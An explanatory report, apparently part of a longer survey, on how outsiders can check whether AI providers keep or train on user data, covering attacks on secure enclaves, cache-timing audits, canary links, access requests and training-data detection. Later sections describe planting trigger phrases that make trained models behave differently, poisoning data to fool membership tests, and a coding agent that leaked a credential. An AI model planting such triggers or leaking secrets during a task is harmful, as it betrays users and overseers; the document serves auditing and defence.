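Intel responded to TEE.fail by repeating that its technology is not meant to resist such physical attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD gives the same reason for planning no mitigations. AMD does accept that the host's software may be hostile, so it is fixing Mior. In effect, the chip makers promise protection against an operator's software attacks but not physical ones.

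Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model" these products are supposed to address. This is a fair criticism of the marketing, since companies sell the technology as a way to keep data private even from the cloud provider.

The chip makers have a reasonable defence, though. An engineer at Ritual, which builds a blockchain network on this hardware, points out in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* that large data centres have armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance. Someone would have to bring in the equipment, install it on a live server and retrieve the data. Several people would probably know, and any of them could talk. The post also quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer, who argues that a cloud company would be foolish to order thefts from its own customers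 when one whistleblower could ruin the business.

This is persuasive for the bank. It is less persuasive when the provider itself might break its promise, because the guards would let the provider's technicians in. Fear of whistleblowers would still deter such a provider, but it also deters providers that offer only a contract. The stolen-key attack also means that fewer people have to know about the deception. One engineer could extract a key from a server in a laboratory, and the colleagues running the fake machines might think they were running an ordinary service.

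When Apple uses Google's data centres, Google's staff can reach the machines, while Apple decides which software its phones will trust. Apple would need Google's help or an intruder to physically tamper with a server there. But the arrangement also exposes the email to a second company's insiders, so it isn't simply safer than using one company.

### What the available defences add

A hardware inventory lists the individual processors that a verifier will accept. If a phone checks the list, it will reject a key stolen from a server that isn't on it. Apple's ledger of the Google hardware in its system is one such inventory. The ledger is append-only, which makes it hard to add a machine for one operation and remove the entry afterwards. But an inventory doesn't protect a listed server from someone who physically opens it, and a provider that controls the list could include a machine it has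 already compromised.

Intel has published a way for operators to sign a statement that they control a particular processor. Resetting the processor gives it a new identity, so reports made with a key stolen before the reset would fail the check. Intel had not released the tools when the Ritual engineer wrote about the scheme. The scheme could help a customer distinguish a real data centre from a machine run by an impostor, but the signature adds very little assurance if the customer distrusts the operator itself.

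Outside observers are more useful in that case. Proof of Cloud, a project several blockchain companies support, sends people to confirm that a particular provider controls a particular machine. Each processor needs its own check, which would be slow for a fleet of thousands. The confirmation can also soon be out of date, because a technician can install DDRop's interposer in minutes after the observer leaves. Observers can make it harder to put a fake machine into service, but someone would have to keep watching to rule out later tampering.

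Apple requires attestation from two vendors (two independent roots of trust), which would stop an attacker who had only a stolen Intel key. The two reports must be tied to the same machine, because otherwise an attacker can forge one and take the other from a different machine, as the NVIDIA case shows. Apple doesn't say which two vendors cover each component. If they are Intel and Google, then Google, as the host, already controls one of the roots. Extra signatures also don't prevent an attack that reads the memory of a correctly attested machine, as DDRop's debugging attack does.

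Non-targetability makes it difficult to steer one person's requests to a compromised server. Suppose *k* of *N* servers are compromised and the system sends each of a task's *s* steps to a random server. The chance that at least one step reaches a compromised server is

1 − (1 − *k*/*N*)ˢ.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten of 10,000 servers are compromised and each step of a twelve-step booking runs on a randomly chosen server. The chance that at least one step runs on a compromised server is about 1.2 per cent, so a spy interested in one particular companion would find this attack frustrating.

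A company collecting training data wouldn't care whose email it got. The same ten servers would receive about 1,000 of every million single-step requests, and the company could keep them all. Random routing is therefore a much better defence against surveillance of one person than against a broken promise about training. However, a company that wanted most of the traffic would have to compromise most of its servers, which makes discovery more likely.

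### Leaks that need no physical access

Google's Private AI Compute tries to separate the sender's identity from the content of a request. A phone first proves to one server that it is genuine, without revealing the request, and gets an anonymous token. It then sends the encrypted request through Cloudflare or Fastly, which can see the phone's internet address but can't read the request. The server running the model reads the request without receiving that address.

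The timing flaw that NCC Group found could undo this separation. If *n* phones authenticated just before a request arrived and were equally likely to have sent it, a guess at the sender would be right with probability 1/*n*. Anderson and colleagues explain that the timing of each of the connection's four steps can narrow the list of possible senders. Unusual habits, such as regularly sending very large documents, could narrow it further.

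The reviewers rated the flaw hard to exploit but considered timing the most prominent privacy risk in the relay, because a lone insider might conceivably use it and would probably not get caught. Google was developing a mitigation. Google and either Cloudflare or Fastly could also identify users by combining their records, for instance under a court order.

An observer can learn roughly how long a request is without reading it, because the system doesn't pad messages to a standard size. The timing of a request can also reveal information, for example when a phone asks for a summary just after an email arrives. These leaks would matter a great deal for an anonymous question about insulin, but less for the hotel email, which already contains the companion's name.

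Other weaknesses affect the connection or the software around the protected area. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted web connection. Binding the attestation to the connection is supposed to stop an operator from attesting one machine and receiving the phone's data on another, but none of the seven methods tested prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

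The Ritual engineer also describes a gap in ordinary protected machines on Google Cloud. The host supplies configuration tables containing code that the protected machine runs, but Google doesn't publish signed reference values for them. A customer could check the main firmware and miss a back door in the tables. Apple's transparency rules for its Google-hosted system should cover this kind of gap if the full design is in place.

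### What a valid attestation supports

When the operator is honest, a valid attestation is strong evidence that the approved software handled the hotel email. The main remaining danger is someone acting against the operator's wishes, such as a bribed technician or a supplier who delivers a server with an interposer already inside. Guards, inventories and prompt updates reduce that danger, and the chip makers' assumption about physical security is fairly reasonable in this case.

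Attestation gives weaker assurance when the operator is careless. It can still detect the wrong software, and it can often detect outdated firmware if the phone refuses servers that haven't installed the latest fixes. But it won't detect an unlocked rack or a contractor left alone with the server for ten minutes. The user can therefore be fairly confident about which program ran, but less confident that nobody else read its memory.

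A valid attestation doesn't by itself prove that a dishonest operator kept the email private. The operator may have forged the report or read the memory of a genuinely attested machine, and the parts for DDRop cost $159. The attestation does establish that the operator either kept to the approved software or defeated the hardware. With a public inventory, properly linked reports from two vendors and random routing, cheating on a large scale would require many altered machines and probably help from people at more than one company. Without these safeguards, one stolen key might be enough to collect a training set while every phone reported a successful check.

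## Testing for retained data and proving deletion

A customer with no access to a provider's machines can still look for signs that the provider has kept text they sent. A later reply may come back suspiciously fast, or something may visit a web address that appeared only in that text. The methods that come closest to proving deletion depend on conditions an ordinary cloud service doesn't meet.

### Timing a provider's cache

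Providers reuse cached computations, so a reply starts sooner when the prompt begins the same way as a recent one. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used this timing difference to audit 17 providers in September and October 2024.

The audit plays a "victim" account against an "attacker" account. To try for a cache hit, the victim sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker then sends one with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending. To produce a miss, the attacker sends letters that nobody has sent before. The researchers limited each reply to a single token (a word or part of one), so the response time mostly reflected how long the model took to process the prompt. The hypotheses were:

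- *H*₀: the provider does not cache prompts at this level of sharing, so both sets of response times come from the same distribution.
- *H*₁: the provider does cache them, so the distributions differ.

The level of cache sharing that a test can detect depends on which accounts it uses. The accounts can belong to one user, to two users in the same organisation, or to two unrelated users. A cache hit between unrelated users means that the cache is global.

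Gu and colleagues collected 250 response times from each procedure and compared them with a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions:

*D* = max over *t* of [*F*ₕ(*t*) − *F*ₘ(*t*)].

*F*ₕ(*t*) is the share of attempted hits that came back within time *t*, and *F*ₘ(*t*) is the share of misses that did. If 80 per cent of attempted hits and 30 per cent of misses came back within 0.2 seconds, *D* would be at least 0.5. The test turns *D* into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no caching. The researchers required a p-value below 10⁻⁸, and divided that threshold by up to six when they ran several versions of a test. With 250 response times each for attempted hits and misses, *D* has to reach roughly 0.27 or 0.28 to meet these thresholds.

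They detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven of the eight shared a cache between unrelated users: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI's shared cache was for an embedding model, which converts text into numbers for uses such as search. For OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chat model and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, users shared a cache only within an organisation, as both companies documented.

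The researchers told the providers about their findings in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding model. That is a good result for a test that cost less than nine dollars per run on a chat model and almost never raises a false alarm.

The timing test has two weaknesses as a test of retention. A hit shows only that the provider kept something made from the prompt until the next request, which may have come seconds later, and the provider may not have stored it on disk. The test can also miss a cache. DeepSeek had announced that it cached prompts on disk, and its replies included a count of the tokens that came from the cache. Gu and colleagues used the count to confirm that they were getting hits, but found no significant difference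 in response times between hits and misses.

Later audits examine gateways such as OpenRouter, which pass customers' requests to many providers. If a gateway sends every request under its own account, a provider that keeps a separate cache for each customer may treat all the gateway's customers as one. Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, investigates whether OpenRouter's shared credentials have this effect. *KeyPooling* (2026) measures the problem on similar relay services, relying mainly on the provider's reported count of cached input. That count would have revealed DeepSeek's cache, but the verifier has to trust the provider to report it accurately.

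Timing results also go out of date. According to *CacheSolidarity* (2026), the strength of the signal depends on the length of the shared text, the size of the model, the load on the system and the hardware. For a provider that passed in 2024, the model size, load and hardware may all have changed since.

### Links that report when something opens them

A canary is a marker planted in data so that later use of the data can be noticed. A canary link is a web address that appears in one place only. Its owner runs the server at that address, so every visit leaves a time and an internet address. A canary credential is a working key to an empty account, and the account's log records any attempt to use it. (Canaries can also help to detect training, by a different method.)

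HD Moore of the security firm Dragos ran by far the biggest test of this kind (Moore, 2026, *Three breaches, endless leaks*). Between July and November 2026, his team sent about two million prompts, each containing its own links and credentials, to widely used AI services. The team could trace each alert to the exact prompt, model, router and privacy setting, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

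Attackers who had broken into three providers set off some of the alerts, and none of the three providers knew of the break-ins until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, the attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October, including requests the provider had rejected before a model ran. Dragos infers that they were copying traffic as it arrived. If so, those alerts don't show that the provider retained anything, because attackers can copy an incoming prompt even if the provider never stores it.

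Other alerts bear more directly on retention. A Chinese AI lab's systems fetched the links in more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or zero data retention. 송 (2026) reports in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* that for prompts sent to models from the Chinese company MiniMax, the visits came 40 to 130 hours later. The session was over by then, so some system must have kept at least the link.

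In a case that took 24 days, someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, and therefore concluded that whoever posted it was reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

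The alert proves that somebody kept the link for 24 days, but it doesn't prove that they kept the surrounding text. Keeping even the link is bad for a request marked zero data retention. Dragos has identified MiniMax as the company that exposed users' data, according to a Reuters report relayed by The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). MiniMax said on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically visited some of them. It said the logs held only links and internet addresses, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Such a log would contain the whole link even if MiniMax had discarded the rest of the prompt.

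Neither an alert nor a log can show why a program opened the link, so somebody has to ask the company.

The alert may not identify the company responsible either. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes from its prompts to the machines that ran the models, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify. A tool such as web search may also have kept the link. One large US provider was still visiting a planted link more than two months after a single request to its search service. OpenRouter applies its zero-retention setting only to the choice of model provider, so a web search tool that keeps the link may not have broken any promise.

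Still, the test led to changes that no privacy policy had. OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models), some as a precaution, according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). OpenRouter is adapting the test to run continuously. Another provider, Together AI, disclosed that it had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and stored them in a private repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential that gave access to the repository. An outsider downloaded the samples, which included five decoy credentials that researchers had planted, according to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026).

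### Why silence proves little

A planted link has to go unvisited for a long time before the lack of visits is evidence that the data wasn't retained. AI in Testing Daily's *Testing End-to-End AI Privacy Beyond Zero Data Retention* (2026) suggests watching the link for 72 hours. That would catch a visit after 40 hours but miss one after 130 hours, and would certainly miss the Feishu chat.

Waiting longer doesn't help if nobody ever opens the link. Suppose a company quietly keeps every email, and something opens one stored link in a thousand. If a verifier plants 500 emails and the visits are independent, the chance of hearing nothing is

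(1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 61 per cent.

Under the formula from the first section, that silence would raise a verifier's confidence in the provider from 50 per cent to only about 62. If a program removed web addresses before saving the text, as training pipelines commonly do, the chance of silence would be 100 per cent, however many emails the verifier planted. Storing the emails on a backup tape also wouldn't trigger any visits to the web addresses in them.

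A provider that wanted to cheat could also look for the bait. A working key to an empty account would tempt a thief, but an insider who suspects a test can leave it alone. Planted links therefore work better against careless companies and thieves than against a provider that keeps data deliberately and has no reason to touch the links.

### Asking for a copy

The GDPR's right of access provides a test that needs no technical skill. Under Article 15, people can ask a company for a copy of their personal data, and the company must also tell them what it uses the data for, who receives it and, where possible, how long it plans to keep it. The company normally has a month to answer. If a user asks after the promised deletion date and receives the hotel email, the reply proves that the provider kept it.

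An organisation's reply that it holds no data about someone is only as reliable as its search. *GDPArrrrr* (2019) gives some evidence of how often such replies are wrong, though it was designed to test whether an impostor could use access requests to steal an identity. James Pavur sent requests in the name of his co-author, Casey Knerr, with her agreement, to about 150 organisations. Of the 83 known to hold data about her, about 5 per cent replied that they had none, and 13 per cent didn't reply at all. About 24 per cent sent her data without checking who was asking, so the test can itself cause a leak. These were ordinary companies in 2019, and an agent provider with data in eleven kinds of store could easily do worse.

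A verifier can measure how well a provider searches for personal data by requesting it while the provider openly admits to holding it. Suppose 20 volunteers have an agent read a test email, then request their data on day five. If only 14 of the 20 replies include the email, the provider's search misses about 30 per cent of what it holds, so an empty reply on day 40 is weaker evidence of deletion. This test accounts for a disorganised provider's poor searches, but a dishonest provider could search properly on day five and lie on day 40. Lying in response to an access request clearly breaks the law, though, and is riskier than leaving a vague privacy policy uncorrected.

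### Proofs of secure erasure

For one kind of machine, a verifier can get real proof of deletion. Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed the method in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), for small devices such as sensors. Instead of looking for the old data, the verifier makes the device fill its memory with something else:

1. The verifier establishes that the device has exactly *n* bits of writable memory.
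2. It sends the device *n* fresh random bits.
3. The device stores them, which overwrites everything it held before.
4. The verifier asks for the bits back and compares them with its own copy.

Random bits can't be compressed, so the device has no room for anything else. If it secretly keeps *r* bits of old data, it can store only *n* − *r* of the new ones and has to guess the rest. Its chance of passing is then at most

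2⁻ʳ.

A toy device with 16 bits of memory that keeps four of them has space for only 12 of the 16 random bits, and it guesses the other four correctly one time in 16. A sensor with 16 kilobytes of memory, or 131,072 bits, might try to keep just the word "insulin". Its seven letters take up 56 bits at eight bits each, so the sensor passes with a probability of at most 2⁻⁵⁶, about one in 72 quadrillion.

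The device also has to be disconnected from other machines during the test, because otherwise it could send the random bits to one of them and fetch them back when asked. This is easy for a sensor on a workbench, but a cloud provider is always connected to other machines, and nobody outside knows how much memory it has. If the provider has *h* bits of storage that the verifier doesn't know about, and *h* is at least *r*, it can move the old data there, fill the declared memory with the random bits and pass every time. Seven spare bytes are enough to hold the word "insulin". The provider could also have copied the email to another company's servers before the test.

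The method would be impractical at that scale anyway. Sending an exabyte of random data (a billion gigabytes) over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection would take about two and a half years, and the provider would have to delete every customer's files to make room.

### Destroying the key

Cloud companies more often delete data by encrypting it and destroying the key. If a provider encrypts the hotel email before saving it, every backup holds only the encrypted version. Destroying the 32-byte key then makes all those copies unreadable, including any on a forgotten tape. The US standards agency NIST accepts this method, which it calls cryptographic erase, in its guidelines on wiping storage media. Apple's servers do something similar when they discard their disk keys at each reboot.

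Destroying the key means an honest provider no longer has to find every backup. It helps an outside verifier much less, because the verifier now has to know that no copy of the key survives, and a key is smaller than an email and easier to hide. The provider also had to decrypt the email to use it, so a debugging trace or a note about the companion's insulin may still be readable somewhere else after the key is destroyed.

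If a provider encrypts all of a customer's data with one key, destroying that key to erase a single email also makes the rest of the data unreadable. To erase data more selectively, the provider needs a separate key for each item or small group of items. A verifier can check in the design documents how keys are meant to be assigned.

Someone other than the provider can hold the key. If the travel company keeps the key in its own hardware and then destroys the key, the company has good evidence that the encrypted copies are useless, provided that the hardware released the key only to attested software that couldn't copy it. That evidence depends on attestation, so it has all the weaknesses of the hardware. The companion also still has to trust the travel company.

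### Quantum certified deletion

Quantum physics makes it possible for the recipient of an encrypted message to certify that they have given up the ability to read it, which ordinary computing can't do. Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam set out a scheme for this in *Quantum Encryption with Certified Deletion* (2020).

The sender encodes random bits in quantum particles, such as single photons. It prepares each photon in one of two incompatible ways and keeps secret which way it used. Measuring a photon in one way destroys any information encoded in the other way. Photons prepared in the first way carry the information needed to unscramble the message, while those prepared in the second way serve as checks. To delete the message, the recipient measures every photon in the second way and sends back the results. This gives the right answers for the check photons and erases the information in the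 others.

If a cheating recipient measures every photon in the first way to preserve the message, each check photon gives a random result, which is right half the time. With 20 check photons, the chance of producing a convincing certificate is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. After an honest deletion, the recipient can't recover the message even if it later obtains the key.

The guarantee holds only if the recipient doesn't get the key until after it deletes the message. It also needs hardware that can send quantum states and store them until deletion. The hotel email meets neither condition. It arrives as ordinary text, which any computer can copy without leaving a trace, and the agent has to read it to change the booking. Once a machine has the readable text, no measurement of the photons can erase it. The scheme could in principle suit an encrypted archive that a company stores for someone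 else and never opens, but an agent has to read the data it works with.

### What the tests can say about the hotel email

| Method | What success would establish | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Cache timing | The provider briefly kept numbers computed from matching text | Says nothing about logs, backups or training sets |
| Planted link | Someone kept the link until it was opened | Stays silent if nobody opens it |
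| Access request | The provider still holds the email or a note about it | Depends on the provider's own search |
| Secure erasure | One isolated device no longer holds the email | The email may be on another machine |
| Key destruction | Encrypted copies are unreadable, if no copy of the key survives | Leaves readable copies and notes untouched |
| Quantum certificate | Nothing, because the email is ordinary text | Doesn't apply |

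Cache timing is nearly useless for detecting the real message. An outsider would have to reproduce the agent's transcript exactly up to the insulin detail. The hotel's confirmation follows a template, so its wording is easier to guess, but the user's own request comes before it. Gu and colleagues couldn't reliably detect a single additional cached token, and every wrong guess is also cached.

Planted links have a different problem, which is that the real email didn't contain one. A tester has to send a test mailbox a fake hotel confirmation that contains a link, have the agent move the booking, and assume that the provider treats the fake like the original. The tester also has to make sure that the mail company's virus scanner and the agent itself don't set off the alert. Even then, the provider could keep a note that says "companion needs insulin storage" for years without setting off the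 alert, because the note doesn't contain the link.

An access request is the only one of these tests that could turn up that note. A tester could sensibly combine it with the fake confirmation by planting the link, waiting until the promised deletion date has passed, and then asking for everything in the account, including memories. If the reply mentions the invented companion's insulin, the provider has kept that detail past that date, whether or not anything ever opened the link.

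## Tests for whether a model was trained on the data

Training a model on the hotel email changes how the model behaves, even if the provider later deletes the email. Outsiders can usually send questions to a released model, and several tests check for a change in behavior that the email could have caused.

### Membership inference

Membership inference guesses from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probabilities of the tokens in the training text. The simplest test computes the model's loss on the disputed text:

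ℓ = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁).

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *x*ᵢ is the *i*-th token. If the loss is below some threshold, the test classifies the text as part of the model's training data.

But a model can also have a low loss on a text it never trained on. A hotel confirmation, for example, follows a template, so a model can predict most of it. A better test subtracts the loss of a reference model, a similar model that did not train on the text. This cancels out much of the text's ordinary predictability.

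Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured how well this works with an almost perfect reference model. They repeated a late training stage of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes its data and training order. They assembled 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, into the training data. The reference was the institute's own model, which had gone through the same stage without the inserted documents.

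The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents new to the model, with one of each pair inserted once into its training data. Without a reference, the tests had an AUROC (the chance that a document from the training data scores higher than one from outside it) between 0.52 and 0.57, where guessing would give 0.5. The near-perfect reference raised the AUROC to 0.767. But when the researchers set the threshold to wrongly flag only 1 per cent of the unseen documents, the test detected just 3.8 per cent of the inserted ones. A refined score detected 8.8 per cent.

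Short, formulaic texts were easier to detect. With a threshold set separately for posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the test caught 52 per cent of them. A hotel confirmation is also short and formulaic, so it might be easier to detect than a scientific paper. However, nobody outside a closed provider has a reference model like the one in this experiment.

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller dataset, tends to leave clearer traces. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) describes a test based on the tokens a model predicts wrongly, where memorised text still gets a higher probability than it should. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the test identified 14 per cent of the training items, compared with 1.8 per cent for earlier work.

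### Why a low loss doesn't prove training

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that better tests of this kind won't solve the problem. To accuse a provider, a verifier has to show that the result would be unlikely if the provider were innocent. For a disputed text *x*, the false positive rate is

FPR = Pr[*T*(*f*, *x*) ∈ *S*], with *f* drawn from Train(*D*₀).

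*D*₀ is the provider's training data without *x*, *f* is a model trained on it, *T* is the test score, and *S* is the range of scores that the verifier treats as proof. The probability covers all the models that the provider's training process could have produced without *x*. The verifier would have to train many such models to estimate it. But the verifier doesn't know the rest of the data or the exact training method, and couldn't afford the computing.

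Researchers have tried to get around this by running the test on texts the model can't have seen, such as articles published after its training data was collected. But those texts differ from the disputed one in other ways. A hotel email written a year later mentions later dates and perhaps a new cancellation policy, and the model may predict it less accurately for those reasons alone.

Even perfectly matched texts don't give the right false-alarm rate. Suppose that half of all models trained without the insulin email would give it a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 1, while all other unseen emails always have a loss of 1. A verifier who treats any loss below 0.5 as proof of training would see no false alarms on the other emails, but would accuse an innocent provider half the time when testing the insulin email.

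Another approach compares the published version of a text with drafts that the author kept private. Zhang and colleagues argue that this test can wrongly flag a model that was never trained on the text. Even if J.K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter over Leo Osborne at random, a model trained only on Wikipedia would assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because the book's publication spread that name through so much other text, including Wikipedia.

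That objection mostly doesn't apply to private email, since few people write articles about a hotel confirmation. But a provider may legitimately train on other users' confirmations from the same hotel chain, if those users have agreed, and this would also make the confirmation being tested more predictable. Banaei and colleagues measured an effect of this kind with scientific papers. Training the model on similar papers raised the average log-probability per token by 0.042 for papers they had deliberately left out. Including a paper in the training data raised it by only a further 0.023.

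Membership tests can also be manipulated. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that planted training data can make a test report a match for a text that was never in the training set, or miss one that was. A provider controls its own training data, so it would be well placed to make a test miss texts it had used.

### A marker drawn at random

Zhang and colleagues propose a test that avoids the missing models. Before the provider sees anything, the verifier draws a marker *x* uniformly at random from a large set *X* and plants it in the data. Later, the verifier ranks every marker in *X* by the model's loss, lowest first, and claims a violation if the planted one is among the first *k*. Then

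FPR ≤ *k*/|*X*|,

where |*X*| is the number of possible markers.

A model that did not train on the planted marker can put at most *k* of the |*X*| markers in the first *k* places. The verifier drew the marker at random, and the draw had no influence on the model, so the chance that the drawn marker is one of those *k* is at most *k*/|*X*|. This bound holds for every model the innocent provider might have trained, so it also holds on average. The verifier doesn't need to retrain anything, because the randomness comes from the draw.

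A tester could write a fake hotel confirmation with the booking reference 580 214 937, drawn at random from the billion possible nine-digit numbers, and have an agent read the email. When a new model comes out, the tester computes its loss on the same sentence with each possible reference. If the provider did not train on the email, the chance that the planted number has the lowest loss is at most one in a billion, and the chance that it is among the lowest ten million is at most 1 per cent. A rank of 400 million would be little evidence of training.

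The tester can draw 999 unused numbers at random and rank the planted number among the 1,000, instead of scoring a billion numbers. If the provider did not train on the data, the planted number is equally likely to land in any position, so its chance of ranking first is one in 1,000.

The bound holds only if the tester fixes the number in advance and keeps it out of any other place where the provider might collect data. Without a record such as a hash lodged with a notary, a critic could say that the tester picked the number after looking at the model. If the tester pastes the fake email into a public bug report, the model could learn the number from there.

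The tester can apply the same idea to pairs of similar fake confirmation emails, flipping a coin to decide which email in each pair the agent reads. If the provider did not train on the emails, the model should favour the one the agent read about half the time. The chance of it favouring that email in all of 13 pairs would then be 1 in 8,192. Using their near-perfect reference, Banaei and colleagues found that 13 pairs gave an 80 per cent chance of detecting training at a 5 per cent false positive rate. With only an earlier published version of the model as the reference, they needed 87 pairs.

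A test with a low false positive rate can still miss a violation. One exposure may barely affect a model, as the experiments with OLMo show. For scientific papers, repetition raised detection at a 1 per cent false positive rate from 6 per cent after one exposure to 79 per cent after eight, although the second figure rests on only about 100 pairs. But providers commonly remove duplicates before training, and a program that masks personal information might replace a nine-digit reference with zeros.

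Zhang and colleagues also accept verbatim extraction as evidence. If a short prompt that doesn't contain the fake email makes the model output several distinctive sentences from it, the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. However, a model is unlikely to recite an email that appeared only once in its training data.

### Later ways of marking data

A tester who can't see the model's probabilities can still examine what it writes. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, hide a mark in the choice of words. They draw 250 pairs of common words at random and keep the list secret. A language model then edits the dataset so that the words in each pair occur together more often, while preserving the text's meaning. After training, they ask the suspect model for 20,000 texts and check whether the words in the secret pairs appear together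 more often than the words in pairs they didn't draw.

Their proof resembles the one for the rank test. Their choice of secret pairs can't have affected a model that never trained on the dataset, so for such a model any excess among those pairs is due to chance, and they can calculate exactly how likely that excess was. They fine-tuned four models of up to 9 billion parameters on exam questions and detected the mark in 58 of 60 runs at the 5 per cent level. When the marked text made up only 0.7 per cent of the training tokens, the typical result was still significant for the two larger models but not for the two smaller ones.

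That suits an organisation with a large archive better than someone with one email. Each marked dataset had 1,000 examples, so a tester would probably need hundreds of fake confirmations. Huang and colleagues also don't claim that their method works against an opponent who thoroughly rewrites the text.

*Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) describes two-part marks made of invisible characters. The tester later gives the model the first part and checks whether the second appears in its output. An email marked this way looks the same to a human reader, but a provider that strips unusual characters from its training text would remove the mark, even if it wasn't trying to hide anything.

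Any mark in the text of an email is harder to detect when the model is trained as an agent. Developers often train agents on recordings of completed tasks, and they normally train the model to reproduce its own actions while masking the text that its tools returned. The hotel email would then influence training as context, but the model would not learn to predict its words. So a provider could break its promise by training on the email, and a random booking number in it might leave almost no trace in the model.

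Meng, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories*, put their mark in the actions in recordings of agents' work. In 5 per cent of the recordings, they add a harmless step, such as visiting a web page to check the connection, and add the sentence "It is an interesting question." to the request. A model trained on the recordings takes the extra step more often when a request contains that sentence. To check that the effect is specific to that sentence, they compare it with a sham phrase, "OK!". With a 7-billion-parameter model, the test's average AUROC was 0.943, and larger models generally learned the mark better.

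The method is designed for dataset owners, who can edit the recordings before anyone trains on them. A user of a provider's agent can influence the provider's records only through the documents, requests and feedback they give the agent.

### Why reinforcement learning is harder to test

In reinforcement learning fine-tuning, a model writes several answers, a scoring system rates them, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. This changes the model's behaviour more than it makes the model memorise text. If an agent reads the hotel email and users reward brief replies, the model may learn to write shorter replies without becoming any better at predicting the email's text.

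Tests based on the loss do badly on data used in reinforcement learning. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) reports a small case study that mixed 64 test items into 640 training prompts for mathematics and found that such tests could detect little after reinforcement learning. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, had more success by comparing a model's behaviour before and after this training, including how often it solved a given problem and how much its answers had changed. They reached an AUROC of about 0.8. But they needed the weights of both the finished model and the version from just before reinforcement learning, which closed providers don't release. Their tasks also had answers that a program could check, such as the solution to an equation.

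### Behavioral Canaries

*Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, April 2026), a paper by three Google researchers, tests whether an outsider can tell that a provider used retrieved documents in reinforcement learning. For agents, the promise not to do this is the one that matters most. Canaries are normally pieces of text that a model might memorise, but the paper instead uses behaviours that it might learn.

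They assume that the provider records four things about each interaction: the document, the user's request, the model's answer and the user's feedback. A compliant provider trains on the request, answer and feedback. A violating one includes the document as well. The tester controls the document, the request and the feedback, and uses all three:

1. The tester puts a rare trigger, such as "[Protocol Marker: 7KQ2]", near the beginning of a fake hotel confirmation.
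2. The request tells the agent to insert a meaningless string, such as ZXYPRKLMQST, early in its answer if the document contains the trigger.
3. When the trigger is present, the tester approves answers with the string a little more often and answers without it a little less often.

In the experiments, a program gave the feedback, approving 60 per cent of good answers and 40 per cent of poor ones. For documents with the trigger, it shifted those rates by at most 10 percentage points but kept average approval about the same as for documents without it, so that the model would have to learn the link between the trigger and the string.

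Training then has two stages. A reward model learns to predict which answers users will approve, and the main model learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly. If the provider includes the documents in training, the reward model can learn to rate answers higher for containing the string when the trigger appears, and the main model picks up some of that preference.

To test the finished model, the researchers take documents that they kept out of training and make two versions of each, *d* without the trigger and *d*\* with it. The score is

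*s* = average of [log *p*(*m* | *d*\*, *q*, *a*) − log *p*(*m* | *d*, *q*, *a*)],

where *m* is the string, *q* is the request and *a* is the beginning of the answer, up to the place where the string would go. A positive score means that the trigger makes the string more likely. The string doesn't have to appear in any answer, which is just as well, because the effect is small. On the main dataset the average score for violating models was about 0.08, and since *e*^0.08 ≈ 1.08, the trigger typically made the string about 8 per cent more likely.

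The trigger shifted the reward model's rating by 0.48, but only about a sixth of this preference carried over to the main model. Chen and colleagues think this is because reinforcement learning usually penalises a model for moving too far from its starting point.

### How well the canaries worked

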